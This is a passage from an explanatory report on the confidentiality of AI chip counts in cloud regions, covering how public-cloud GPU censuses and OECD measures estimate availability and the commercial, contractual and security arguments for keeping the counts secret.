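# AI chip counts in cloud regions: why they are confidential, how outsiders estimate them, and what the gap changes

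## Cloud regions, accelerators and the different things a count can mean

Most AI systems run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. These include graphics processors (GPUs) and custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Owners install them in data centres, often by the thousand, and some rent them out over the internet. The customer picks a cloud region, a named group of linked data centres in one area, and the work runs there. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a research count that found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with accelerators. Anyone can look up which types of accelerator a region offers, but the large cloud companies treat the number of chips there as confidential.

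São Paulo is a typical case, where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has announced new machines in two notices without giving quantities. In August 2025 it began renting out a new size of machine there with a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that many developers use to train large models. The notice, *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (AWS, 2025), lists the regions and the ways of paying in each. A year later AWS (2026) added São Paulo to the regions where it offers machines with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, a newer Nvidia design.

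A customer can also use a command to look up which types of machine AWS offers in a given place (AWS calls a rented machine an "instance"). According to AWS's *DescribeInstanceTypeOfferings*, each entry in the reply lists the type of machine, the kind of location and the location itself. The reply doesn't include a count, so it would be the same whether São Paulo held 200 H100s or 200,000.

The ways a customer can pay for GPUs in a region are a poor guide to how many the region holds. In 2025 a customer could rent the single-H100 machine on demand in São Paulo and Jakarta, while the notice listed Virginia and Ohio only under Capacity Blocks, a scheme for booking GPUs ahead for a set period. This might suggest that São Paulo had more GPUs than Virginia, but experts interviewed for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), a study of where cloud GPUs are, generally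 agreed that US regions were likely to hold more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that demand in Virginia was so heavy that AWS preferred to ration GPUs by booking.

### Owners and tenants

A hyperscaler, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Alibaba, is a company that runs very large data centres around the world and rents them out as a cloud service. The public cloud is the computing that these companies rent on demand to any paying customer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that "public" is used here as in "public house", so it does not refer to government.

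A private cluster, by contrast, is a group of linked accelerators that its owner or a single tenant uses and other customers cannot rent. Meta trained its early Llama models on clusters of this kind. Governments also fund scientific supercomputers, mainly for academic and military users. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which reviews countries' computing infrastructure, lists supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions in separate columns and does not equate a commercial region with a supercomputer.

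Public cloud capacity is hard to tell apart from private clusters because a hyperscaler can own both, sometimes on one site. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, but the arrangement for any given site is often secret, according to *Methodology*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres. An observer may therefore know that a building is full of accelerators without knowing whether customers of the nearest cloud region can use any of them.

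### From the company down to the chip

Chips can be counted at several levels, each contained in the one above. A company runs many regions. Each region contains one or more availability zones, and AWS defines a zone as one or more separate data centres with their own power, networking and connectivity. The data centres hold servers, which hold the chips.

AWS's *Availability Zones* says the zones in a region are separated by up to 60 miles (about 100 km) so that one flood or power failure does not take down two of them. A region's chip count is therefore a total across scattered buildings, and the chips may not all be connected as one machine. For training a large model, the size of the largest connected cluster may matter more than the total. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances* advertises clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or H200s on a single network but does not say which regions have one that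 large.

*SageServe* (2025), a study of how to run language models on Microsoft's cloud, gives a rare indication of how many GPUs a whole region might hold. It describes regions with a mix of GPU generations and says each region "may have 1000s" of eight-GPU machines. Two thousand such machines would be 16,000 GPUs. But the phrase describes a model of US regions, and the paper gives no count for any of them.

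Confusion between servers and chips can also cause counting errors. AWS rents out machines with either one or eight H100s, so converting a number of machines into a number of chips requires knowing the machine size. Nvidia's product names add to the confusion. Its GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a server called the GB200 NVL72 contains 72 B200s, or 36 superchips. "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" in a press report could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs, 100,000 if the writer meant superchips, or 3.6 million if the writer meant whole servers. Epoch AI finds that such reports usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

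### Installed, working, offered, free

If someone published "the number of H100s in São Paulo", the figure could refer to any of at least four counts, which can differ by a factor of a hundred. The table shows them for an invented region.

| Quantity | What it includes | Invented region | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Every accelerator physically present | 20,000 | Deliveries and removals |
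| Powered and working | Installed chips that have electricity and function | 18,000 | New power connections, faults, repairs |
| Offered to the public | Working chips that general customers may rent, including those rented now | 6,000 | The provider's decisions about who gets what |
| Free to rent | Offered chips that nobody is using at the moment | 160 | Customers starting and stopping work |

Of the 20,000 chips in this region, 1,400 are waiting for power and 600 are broken. Of the 18,000 that work, the provider keeps 9,000 for its own products and research and has leased 3,000 to one AI developer. The remaining 6,000 are in 750 eight-GPU servers, and public cloud customers occupy 730 of these. That leaves 20 servers with 160 chips, so the region has 125 times as many chips as a newcomer could rent. A newcomer who asks for 25 servers gets an error message and might wrongly conclude that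 the region is tiny.

Some companies have chips they cannot power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. Microsoft was short of power and of what Nadella called warm shells, which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as data centre buildings that are ready except for the computers. Chips in a warehouse appear in Nvidia's sales but are not part of a region's installed count.

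The gap between working and offered chips is probably the largest of the three at some providers. Microsoft (2026) said on its January 28 earnings call that much of its GPU capacity goes to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, and to internal research. Converge Digest reports that, according to finance chief Amy Hood, Microsoft's public cloud, Azure, would have grown by "over 40" percent if it had received all the GPUs delivered in the previous two quarters. Hood told analysts to read the Azure forecast as a guide to the capacity Microsoft allocates to Azure, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. By July, Stanciuc (2026) was reporting in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Copilot got chips ahead of Azure customers. Management can thus change the number of chips on offer without changing the hardware.

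Free capacity is the most volatile of the four. When a region runs short, an AWS customer gets an "insufficient instance capacity" error. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* advises waiting a few minutes, since "capacity can shift frequently". It also suggests splitting a request for 15 machines into three requests for five machines each, or 15 requests for one machine each, so whether a customer gets machines depends partly on how they divide the request. In the invented region, a single tenant who shuts down 40 servers triples the free stock from 160 chips to 480 without changing the installed count.

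A different error, "instance limit exceeded", means that the customer has reached AWS's cap on how many machines each account may run in a region, which is unrelated to stock. Shortages are common enough on Azure that Foley (2026) opened the October issue of *Compass Point*, a monthly briefing for Microsoft's business customers, with a checklist for people who run into allocation errors.

### Adding unlike chips

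Even a perfect installed count would mislead if it simply added up chips. A region with 10,000 old GPUs can be weaker than one with 4,000 new ones. Analysts get round this by converting every chip to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mix of accelerators as the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\sum_i n_i P_i}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, and $P_i$ is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second for one such chip. The divisor is the H100's peak, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* also gives as 1,979 trillion. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation; shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose this format because, as far as it knows, most training runs of the most advanced models use it.

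The word "dense" matters because Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the figure on the data sheet. Most uses can't take advantage of this mode. The H100's advertised speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its dense speed. Anyone who compares another chip's advertised speed with the H100's dense speed, without halving it first, will count that chip twice.

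*Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical handbook, lists speeds for common chips that can be used to convert them to H100e. AMD's MI300X reaches about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which makes it 1.32 H100e. The handbook has no 8-bit floating-point speed for the older Nvidia A100, but that chip handles 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit rate of 312 trillion operations per second, which makes it 0.32 H100e. For example, a region with 10,000 A100s, 4,000 H100s and 1,000 MI300Xs would have 15,000 chips but only about 8,500 H100e. A region with only 9,000 H100s would have fewer chips but more computing power.

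The number format can change a cluster's advertised speed as much as the chips do. AWS says its largest H100 clusters reach up to 20 exaflops, or 20 × 10^18 operations per second. At the H100's dense 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second, 20,000 chips would reach 19.8 exaflops, so the advertised number is evidently a 16-bit one. The H100-equivalent is based on 8-bit operations, and by that measure the same cluster would reach almost 40 exaflops.

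The H100e unit measures peak arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and the network around it. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 and so counts as 1.0 H100e, though it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80 and moves data in and out of it over 40 percent faster. Developers also increasingly run finished models using 4-bit numbers, which newer chips support and the H100 does not, and a unit based on 8-bit performance leaves out this advantage. Lehdonvirta and colleagues doubt that computing is a fungible commodity, because a system that excels at one task may do badly at another. That seems right as a warning about fine comparisons, but errors of this kind hardly matter when estimating whether a region holds 200 H100e or 200,000.

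### Who wants the number

Governments are the most obvious audience. A state can enforce rules most easily on machines inside its own borders, for instance by requiring a data centre to check that a developer complies with the law before it trains a model there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with such machines are better placed to impose their rules on AI than states without them. (American and Chinese law can also compel a home company to hand over data that it stores abroad.) But this power depends on how much computing capacity the state hosts. A country whose only GPU region holds 200 H100s can inspect some local start-ups, but the developers of the largest models will never need to go there. For this purpose, the relevant count is the number of working chips, including those in private use. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adds economic reasons for hosting chips,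 such as jobs and investment, and the shorter delays that users notice when the chips are nearby.

In 2024, when Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote, the United States barred sales of A100s and H100s to China and was considering limits on renting such chips to Chinese developers through the cloud. Export-control officials would want the installed count to detect smuggling, because they could compare it with the number of chips shipped. To judge how much computing a Chinese developer could rent without importing chips, they would need the number on offer in each region outside China.

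Grid planners care about how much electricity the chips use. SemiAnalysis estimates that one H100 draws about 1.37 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 200 H100s need about 0.27 megawatts, roughly the demand of a large shop, while 200,000 need about 274 megawatts, roughly the output of a power station. Location also matters because the load is geographically concentrated. According to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific together host over 90 percent of leading firms' projected AI computing capacity, with dense clusters in states such as Virginia and Texas.

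Cloud customers want to know whether a region has enough capacity for their job. American physicists who work on ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, faced this question when they planned to move some of their computing to the cloud. Their *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) tells readers to choose a large enough region, but also says that the capacity of regions and zones is confidential. The physicists expected any region to be much larger than any computing centre in the experiments' own worldwide network. For more exact information, they referred readers to the providers' capacity teams, who usually suggest suitable regions "while not disclosing too many details".

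## How researchers count cloud regions, and what they found

Unlike the physicists, who could ask a provider's capacity team, a researcher comparing dozens of countries has to rely on public information about which regions exist and which chip types each one offers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues collected this information in 2023 and describe the result as the first attempt to map the world's public cloud GPUs. This report calls such studies region censuses. The main later censuses use the same method or grew out of it.

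### The census of October 2023

The researchers chose six providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Together, these six had the great majority of the public cloud market, both worldwide and in each part of the world. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every public region as of October 2023. Providers usually name a region after a nearby city, so the researchers could place each one roughly on a map using a database of world cities.

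For each region, they recorded the provider, the country and which of the five Nvidia GPUs they considered most relevant to AI were available there. Three were successive top models: the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). The other two, the H800 and A800, were versions that Nvidia introduced in 2023 to get around American limits on exports to China, before the US extended the limits to cover them. None of the six companies offered either of these two chips anywhere, even in China.

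The entry for a Brazilian region might therefore consist of a company name, "Brazil", one yes and four noes. Like the reply to the AWS command, it contains no GPU count. The authors call this "a notable weakness" of their approach and say that "it does not consider how many GPUs of each type" a region makes available. They also left out memory and the size of the largest cluster.

The researchers also left out custom chips "for logistical reasons". This is a large omission, since they think Google's TPUs probably make up a significant fraction of all AI computing. A Google region full of TPUs but without any of the five Nvidia chips would count as having no AI hardware.

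The researchers then counted the regions in each country. They counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China because its legal system is partly separate and the providers make the same distinction. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries were GPU-enabled, meaning that they offered at least one of the five chips. China had 27 GPU-enabled regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the 52 in all other countries. The table gives the figures for a few countries.

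| Country | All regions | GPU-enabled | Offering H100 | Offering A100 | Offering V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

China had more GPU-enabled regions than the United States, but fewer with advanced chips. The United States had eight of the world's nine H100 regions and twice as many A100 regions as China. Chinese regions also offered less variety. Of China's 27 GPU-enabled regions, nine offered the A100 and 19 the V100, so only one can have offered both, compared with at least 13 in the United States. Export controls explain much of this. Chinese providers imported some A100s before the controls took effect, but the controls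 covered the H100 from its launch.

The census's count of zero H100s in China means only that cloud companies list none there, as TIME pointed out when it reported on the census in 2024. By then the press had reported a black market in smuggled chips. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that smuggled GPUs would probably end up in private clusters, because a cloud company that offered them openly would risk its dealings with Nvidia.

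Outside the two big countries, the numbers are so small that one entry can change a country's profile. For instance, the paper says the United States was the only country with more A100 regions than V100 regions, but its own table shows that Israel, Italy and Sweden each had one A100 region and no V100 region.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The researchers sort countries by the best chip offered in any of their cloud regions. A country with at least one region offering the A100 or H100 belongs to the "Compute North". If the best chip on offer is the V100, the country belongs to the "Compute South". All other countries, including those with no cloud region, form the "Compute Desert".

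The division between the Compute North and Compute South reflects what their chips are good for. A100s and H100s are the most relevant chips for training, the process that creates a model. V100s may be too slow for training, but they still work well enough for inference, which means running a finished model. A government in the Compute North could therefore regulate model training, while one in the Compute South would mostly be limited to controlling which finished models run on its territory.

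By this rule, 17 countries had training-grade chips: the United States, China and 15 others. Another 13 were in the Compute South. The names are modeled on "Global North" and "Global South", and the groups match fairly closely. The exceptions were India, the only Global South country among the 15, and Switzerland, the only Global North country among the 13.

According to the table, the Desert contains every lower-income and lower-middle-income country except India, but it also includes rich countries. Nine countries had cloud regions without any of the five GPUs: Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

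Finland is the oddest of these cases because the town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The count excluded LUMI because it is not a public cloud, and it would have excluded AMD chips in a public cloud too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that LUMI does not change the North-South divide, since it is in the European Union. That is true globally, but anyone who looks up Finland in the results will still get the wrong idea of what computing hardware the country has.

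A single listing is enough to move a country from one group to another. Brazil was in the Compute South in 2023, with one V100 region. Under the 2023 rule, AWS's single-H100 machine in São Paulo would move Brazil to the Compute North, while another 100,000 V100s would leave it in the Compute South.

### What the experts said about quantities

To try to fill in the missing quantities, the authors interviewed ten experts between October 2023 and April 2024: two in policy, three at hyperscalers and five in research. They found them through their own professional networks and through referrals from those contacts.

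Providers treat GPU quantities, and especially their distribution across regions, as "highly confidential information", according to the paper. None of the ten informants was "willing or able" to give concrete figures or to say where the public could find them. That wording leaves open whether the three hyperscaler employees withheld the figures or did not know them.

The experts were more forthcoming about regional differences, saying that the quantity of a given GPU type probably varies a lot between regions and between providers. One said that hyperscalers had managed to seem "almost omnipotent when it comes to compute or storage", which was "not quite the reality". Some regions have so few GPUs that only a handful of customers can use them at once, or that training anything beyond a limited size would take unreasonably long. The experts thought AWS and Microsoft had the largest GPU clusters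 in the cloud, but one added that "regions are definitely not identical in this respect".

One informant also explained why a provider might distribute chips very unequally across regions. Few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so it makes little sense to spread the hardware for it evenly. A provider would rather have "a few super units" with a critical mass of chips. Developers elsewhere can usually send their training work there without losing much performance, but inference benefits from being close to users. On this account, providers would spread modest numbers of older chips widely and concentrate the newest ones in a few regions.

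The authors conclude from the interviews that including quantities "would probably not challenge the major patterns" in the census, "but more likely amplify them". The United States already had most of the regions with the newest chips, and the experts expected American regions to be better stocked too, so counting chips should widen its lead. The authors also report that regions in China might hold more V100s to make up for the chips' weaker performance. That would strengthen another pattern in the census, in which the United States has better chips and China has more regions.

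This is informed opinion, and the claim about China is hedged with "might". Some of the experts were plainly guessing. One began a remark about North America getting new GPUs first with "I would assume". Still, the expectation about the United States fits the commercial logic of the super units. The interviews are much less helpful for comparing chip counts in countries in the middle of the table, such as Japan, with four GPU-enabled regions, and Singapore, with five.

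TIME reports that the researchers considered the census the closest up-to-date public estimate of where the most advanced AI chips are, and a good proxy for the bigger picture.

### Nine providers in 2024

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, using data from the end of 2024. They wanted to find out which countries control the AI computing they depend on, so they examined how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

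They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which are small globally but important in Europe. The nine companies together had about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro quotes the paper at some length and gives its main results, which are shown here beside those of the 2023 census.

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
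| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| of which suitable for training | 17 | 24 |
| of which inference only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the US | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in the EU | 9 | 27 |

The 2023 paper gives an EU total of 11, but its rows for the member states add up to nine. The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, gave the number of countries at the end of 2024 as 32. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*, which draws on the Times, repeats that number. The figure of 33 is more likely to be right, since it is the sum of the 24 training countries and the nine inference-only ones.

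The two censuses counted different things, so the table does not simply show a year of growth. The later census covered accelerators from several makers, as the Times article shows by describing three AI sites run by Chinese firms outside China that used no Nvidia chips. The 2023 census would not have counted those sites. The new European providers ran only six of the 132 regions, so they can account for at most six of the EU's additional regions.

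Some countries also dropped out of the count. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a V100 region in 2023, but a year later Brazil was the only South American country found to have AI chips in the public cloud. The count for China fell by five regions. Providers may have stopped offering old GPUs in these countries, or the researchers may have stopped counting them. Neither would mean that the countries had fewer chips than before.

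The new census is most informative about ownership. According to the Times, American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The American companies had 63 of their regions (72 percent) abroad, and the Chinese companies had 19. The share of the American companies' cloud chips that were abroad may differ from 72 percent.

The first of the paper's three questions is "how much AI compute a country has", but its method can only answer with a number of regions. ITPro quotes a caveat that smaller local providers outside the census "may nevertheless make meaningful contributions" to computing capacity in their home markets. The Times said companies and governments often keep the locations and power of AI data centres secret. When it asked the nine providers about the findings, seven declined to comment.

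### The OECD's version

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics and advises governments, took up the method in October 2025. Its working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, sorts economies by the AI computing that public clouds offer on their territory. The results are meant for an OECD index on AI. In its summary of the paper, the OECD says the method is reliable, transparent and cheap compared with the alternatives. The method's main limitation is that it shows whether a type of chip is available at a location, "but not the quantity".

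The OECD worked on the paper with researchers from Oxford University Innovation, and Lehdonvirta is the first author. Its pilot results are from the 2023 census, regrouped for OECD members. Thirteen members had chips suitable for training, and four more had chips suitable only for inference. Because both publications use the same census results, their agreement does not independently confirm either one.

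The number 101 appears in both the original paper and the OECD's summary, but with different meanings. In the paper it is the number of GPU-enabled regions worldwide, while in the summary it is the number of regions in OECD countries, with or without GPUs. Both are correct. The regions listed for OECD members in the original table add up to 101, of which only 52 had GPUs.

The OECD has since automated the count and made it more detailed. A program now queries each provider's API, the interface that lets software retrieve information from the provider's systems. It retrieves the list of regions and availability zones, then the types of machine on offer in each zone, then the chips in each type of machine. The AWS command described earlier is one such query. Anyone with an ordinary account could do the same, and the OECD says it uses no confidential data. The count covers Google, Microsoft,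 AWS, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, with Huawei, Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave due to follow.

The OECD sorts chips into tiers based on their documented capabilities and expert advice. Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adapt a finished model with further training) and run them. This tier includes Nvidia's A100, H100 and newer B200 and B300, along with custom chips that were missing in 2023, such as AWS's Trainium and several of Google's TPUs. Tier 2 chips, such as the V100, can fine-tune and run models. Tier 3 chips, such as Nvidia's T4, can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are not useful for AI. Some chips are evidently hard to classify, since an older Google chip, the TPU v3, appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

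The zone then takes the tier of its best chip. A single server with A100s puts a zone in Tier 1, the same tier as a zone with 50,000 B300s. The OECD acknowledges that the presence of a GPU model in a zone "does not quantify the number of GPUs deployed" and that providers "do not disclose detailed capacity metrics via public APIs".

From the zones the OECD calculates a share for each country and tier:

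$$s_{c,t} = \frac{Z_{c,t}}{Z_c}$$

Here $Z_{c,t}$ is the number of zones in country $c$ whose best chip is in tier $t$, and $Z_c$ is the total number of zones there. The share shows how common good chips are among a country's zones, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of how many chips the country has. A small country with two zones, one of which has a single A100 server, would have a Tier 1 share of 50 percent. A large country with 60 zones, 20 of them full of B300s, would have a share of 33 percent. If the large country opened ten more zones for ordinary office software, its share would drop to 29 percent although it had lost no chips.

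Counting zones also makes the results hard to compare with the Oxford figures. A provider that divides its regions into more zones will appear larger for the same hardware. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity, which would give some indication of scale.

### Lists that keep changing

All these counts go out of date quickly because region lists keep changing. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six providers opened 15 regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, and had 238 by January 2026. The new locations included Microsoft's region in Belgium, one of the nine countries that had cloud regions but no listed GPUs in 2023. However, Alibaba's website showed two Chinese regions, Fuzhou and Nanjing, as closing down, and Google had dropped six countries from its list of planned locations.

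The S&P figures imply about 223 regions at the end of 2024, close to the 225 that Hawkins and her co-authors found. The agreement is a coincidence, because the two lists have only four providers in common. S&P counted Oracle and IBM but left out Huawei, Tencent and the three European companies. It also included a new AWS region for secret US government work, which ordinary customers cannot rent. The S&P count does not include information on accelerators.

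Lehdonvirta's group, based at Aalto University in Finland and at Oxford, has also extended its own data. The European Research Council and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation fund the group, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)*. In March 2026 the group published a dataset that covers the same nine providers as the 2024 census and goes back to 2006. Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository*, describe it as a record of availability zones by provider, country and year. Researchers can use it to follow the spread of the cloud over two decades, though the description doesn't mention the types or number of chips in the zones.

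## Why the counts stay confidential: business reasons, contracts and law

A provider has to know how many chips each of its regions holds, if only to decide when to order more. The figures missing from the censuses therefore exist, but the companies choose not to publish them and seldom explain why in public. The fullest statement of the industry's reasons comes from a dispute over a related subject, the energy use of European data centres. In late 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was drafting rules that would make data centres report figures such as electricity use and floor area. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to parts of the draft. Several of its arguments would also apply to chip counts, although its response isn't about them.

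### Competitors

DIGITALEUROPE warned that a competitor who learned how many racks (server cabinets) a data centre has could work out what hardware the operator uses and what services it sells. It called this "reverse engineering" and said the risk grows when several figures are disclosed together.

A competitor could realistically estimate a data centre's GPU count from its power capacity and number of racks. Suppose a data centre has 10 megawatts available for its computing equipment. With 1,000 racks, that averages 10 kilowatts per rack, which suggests ordinary servers. With only 80 racks, the average is 125 kilowatts, and little except the densest AI equipment draws that much. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is in that range, so a competitor could guess that the building holds about 80 of them, with 5,760 GPUs in total.

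A published chip count would save the competitor this work and help it estimate the provider's AI revenue. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that hyperscalers publish hourly prices but do not formally split their revenue and profit between AI and ordinary cloud services. In the first section's invented region, customers were renting 5,840 of the 6,000 chips on offer. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, they would pay about $153 million a year. The true figure would be lower, since large customers negotiate discounts. A competitor would also have to guess how many chips were in use, but in a shortage it could assume that nearly all were. With a new count every quarter, it could see where demand was growing and build there.

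DIGITALEUROPE makes the point about hardware; the steps from chips to revenue and from revenue to building plans are inference. Together they make the best case for hiding region totals, because the total itself is valuable even without building addresses or tenant names. But a competitor deciding where to build next year would learn much less from a two-year-old count, so delaying publication would meet most of this objection. DIGITALEUROPE instead asked the authorities to erase the reported figures within two years.

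### Suppliers and landowners

Providers might also want to protect their bargaining position with Nvidia, though this is an outsider's inference and DIGITALEUROPE does not mention it. Nvidia already knows roughly how many GPUs it sells to each large customer. It could use a full count to learn how many competing chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, a customer has installed, and so how easily that customer could manage without Nvidia. But a company-wide total would reveal this just as well, so this motive does not explain why providers would hide regional figures in particular.

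Landowners have more use for local information. The zones of an AWS region are fairly close together, so AWS can't easily expand a region by buying land far away. An owner of a suitable site who learned that the region had gained 50,000 chips in a year could raise the price, guessing that AWS would soon need more space. However, the owner would get most of this advantage just from knowing that the buyer was AWS. The chips also arrive after the provider has bought the land for them. Landowners' bargaining power is therefore a reason to keep the next purchase secret, but a poor reason to hide the chip counts at existing sites.

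### Customers

Publishing chip counts would undermine the almost omnipotent image that one of the census's experts described. A start-up in São Paulo that saw only 400 H100s in its local region might plan its growth elsewhere, perhaps with another provider. No provider gives this as a reason for confidentiality, and it would be awkward to do so because it amounts to protecting sales by keeping customers poorly informed.

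The companies also don't hide that they are short of chips, as Microsoft's statements to investors show. But customers can't find out which regions have the worst shortages.

A better argument for keeping some counts from customers is that revealing them would make shortages worse. If customers could see that only 160 chips were free, some would rent them before they needed them, for fear of finding none later. This would justify hiding how many chips are free at any given hour, but not how many are installed, because that number changes slowly and gives customers no such reason to rush.

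### Tenants

The industry's most specific confidentiality concerns are about the data of colocation customers. In a colocation data centre, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own servers. DIGITALEUROPE objected that the Commission's rules would make these customers give the operator confidential and possibly competitive data, and said that clauses in their contracts made reporting harder. eco, the German internet industry's association, also argued that publishing some of the indicators would conflict with contracts.

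Uptime Institute, a firm that advises and certifies data centres, proposed that whoever operates the IT equipment report its capacity directly to the national or EU database under an anonymous identifier, so that the landlord would not have to collect the figures. This would keep tenants' figures from their landlords, but a published regional total could still reveal roughly how much capacity a tenant has if that tenant accounts for most of it.

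Statistics offices face the same difficulty when they publish sales for an industry with one dominant company. One common test, the p-percent rule, treats a total as unsafe if

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

Here $X$ is the total, $x_1$ is the largest share and $x_2$ is the second largest. The second-largest company can subtract its own share from the total to estimate the largest company's share. This estimate is too high by the combined share of the remaining companies. If that error is smaller than $p$ percent of the largest share, the total reveals too much about that company's share.

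Suppose $p$ is 10 and a region has 20,000 chips. If the largest tenant uses 8,000 and the second-largest uses 3,000, the other tenants use 9,000. The second tenant would overestimate the largest tenant's count by more than 100 percent, so the provider could safely publish the total. If the largest tenant instead uses 16,000, the others use only 1,000, and the second tenant's estimate would be off by about 6 percent. That is less than 10 percent, so a statistics office would withhold the total or combine the region with a neighbouring one.

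Protecting tenants' secrets therefore justifies hiding the chip totals of some regions, but not all. Unfortunately, the regions where hiding is justified may include some of the most important ones, where a provider has built a huge cluster for a single AI developer.

### Physical attack

DIGITALEUROPE also argued in January 2024 that figures on energy use and data traffic could show "bad actors" which locations are strategically important and so where to focus attacks. On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Gulf. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

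Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another came down near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of the three availability zones in the UAE region went offline. The distance between zones gives little protection when several drones attack at once. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery and advised them to move their work to other parts of the world.

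The attack is good evidence that data centres are military targets, but not that chip counts would help an attacker. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres "have an address, and that address can be hit by a drone". A chip total for a region whose buildings are scattered over dozens of miles doesn't show which one to hit. Amazon withheld its chip counts, and that evidently did not protect these sites either.

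A total might still help an attacker choose between regions, but Iran gave a different reason for the Bahrain strike. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the Iranian news agency Fars said the aim was to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". The 2023 census found none of the five GPUs it looked for in either Bahrain or the UAE. Their hardware may well have changed by 2026, but neither country was an obvious target for an attacker going by the number of AI chips in the public cloud. Security is a good reason to withhold addresses and the sizes of individual buildings, but a weak reason to withhold a region's total and an even weaker one to withhold a total for several regions.

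### Local opposition

In its response, DIGITALEUROPE worried about access requests "from competitors and NGOs", the latter presumably including environmental groups. In *Copy, paste, govern*, AlgorithmWatch infers that the technology companies want to hold back growing opposition to data centres, and cites an estimate that 48 projects worth at least $156 billion were blocked or stalled in the United States in 2025. AlgorithmWatch campaigns for more disclosure, so its reading of the companies' motives is not neutral, but DIGITALEUROPE's concern about NGOs gives it some support.

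Opponents of data centres mostly want figures on electricity and water, but they could use a chip count to estimate electricity use. Companies understandably want to avoid a fight over each building. That doesn't make the count a trade secret, and neighbours who share a power grid with the building just as understandably want to know it.

### What companies publish willingly

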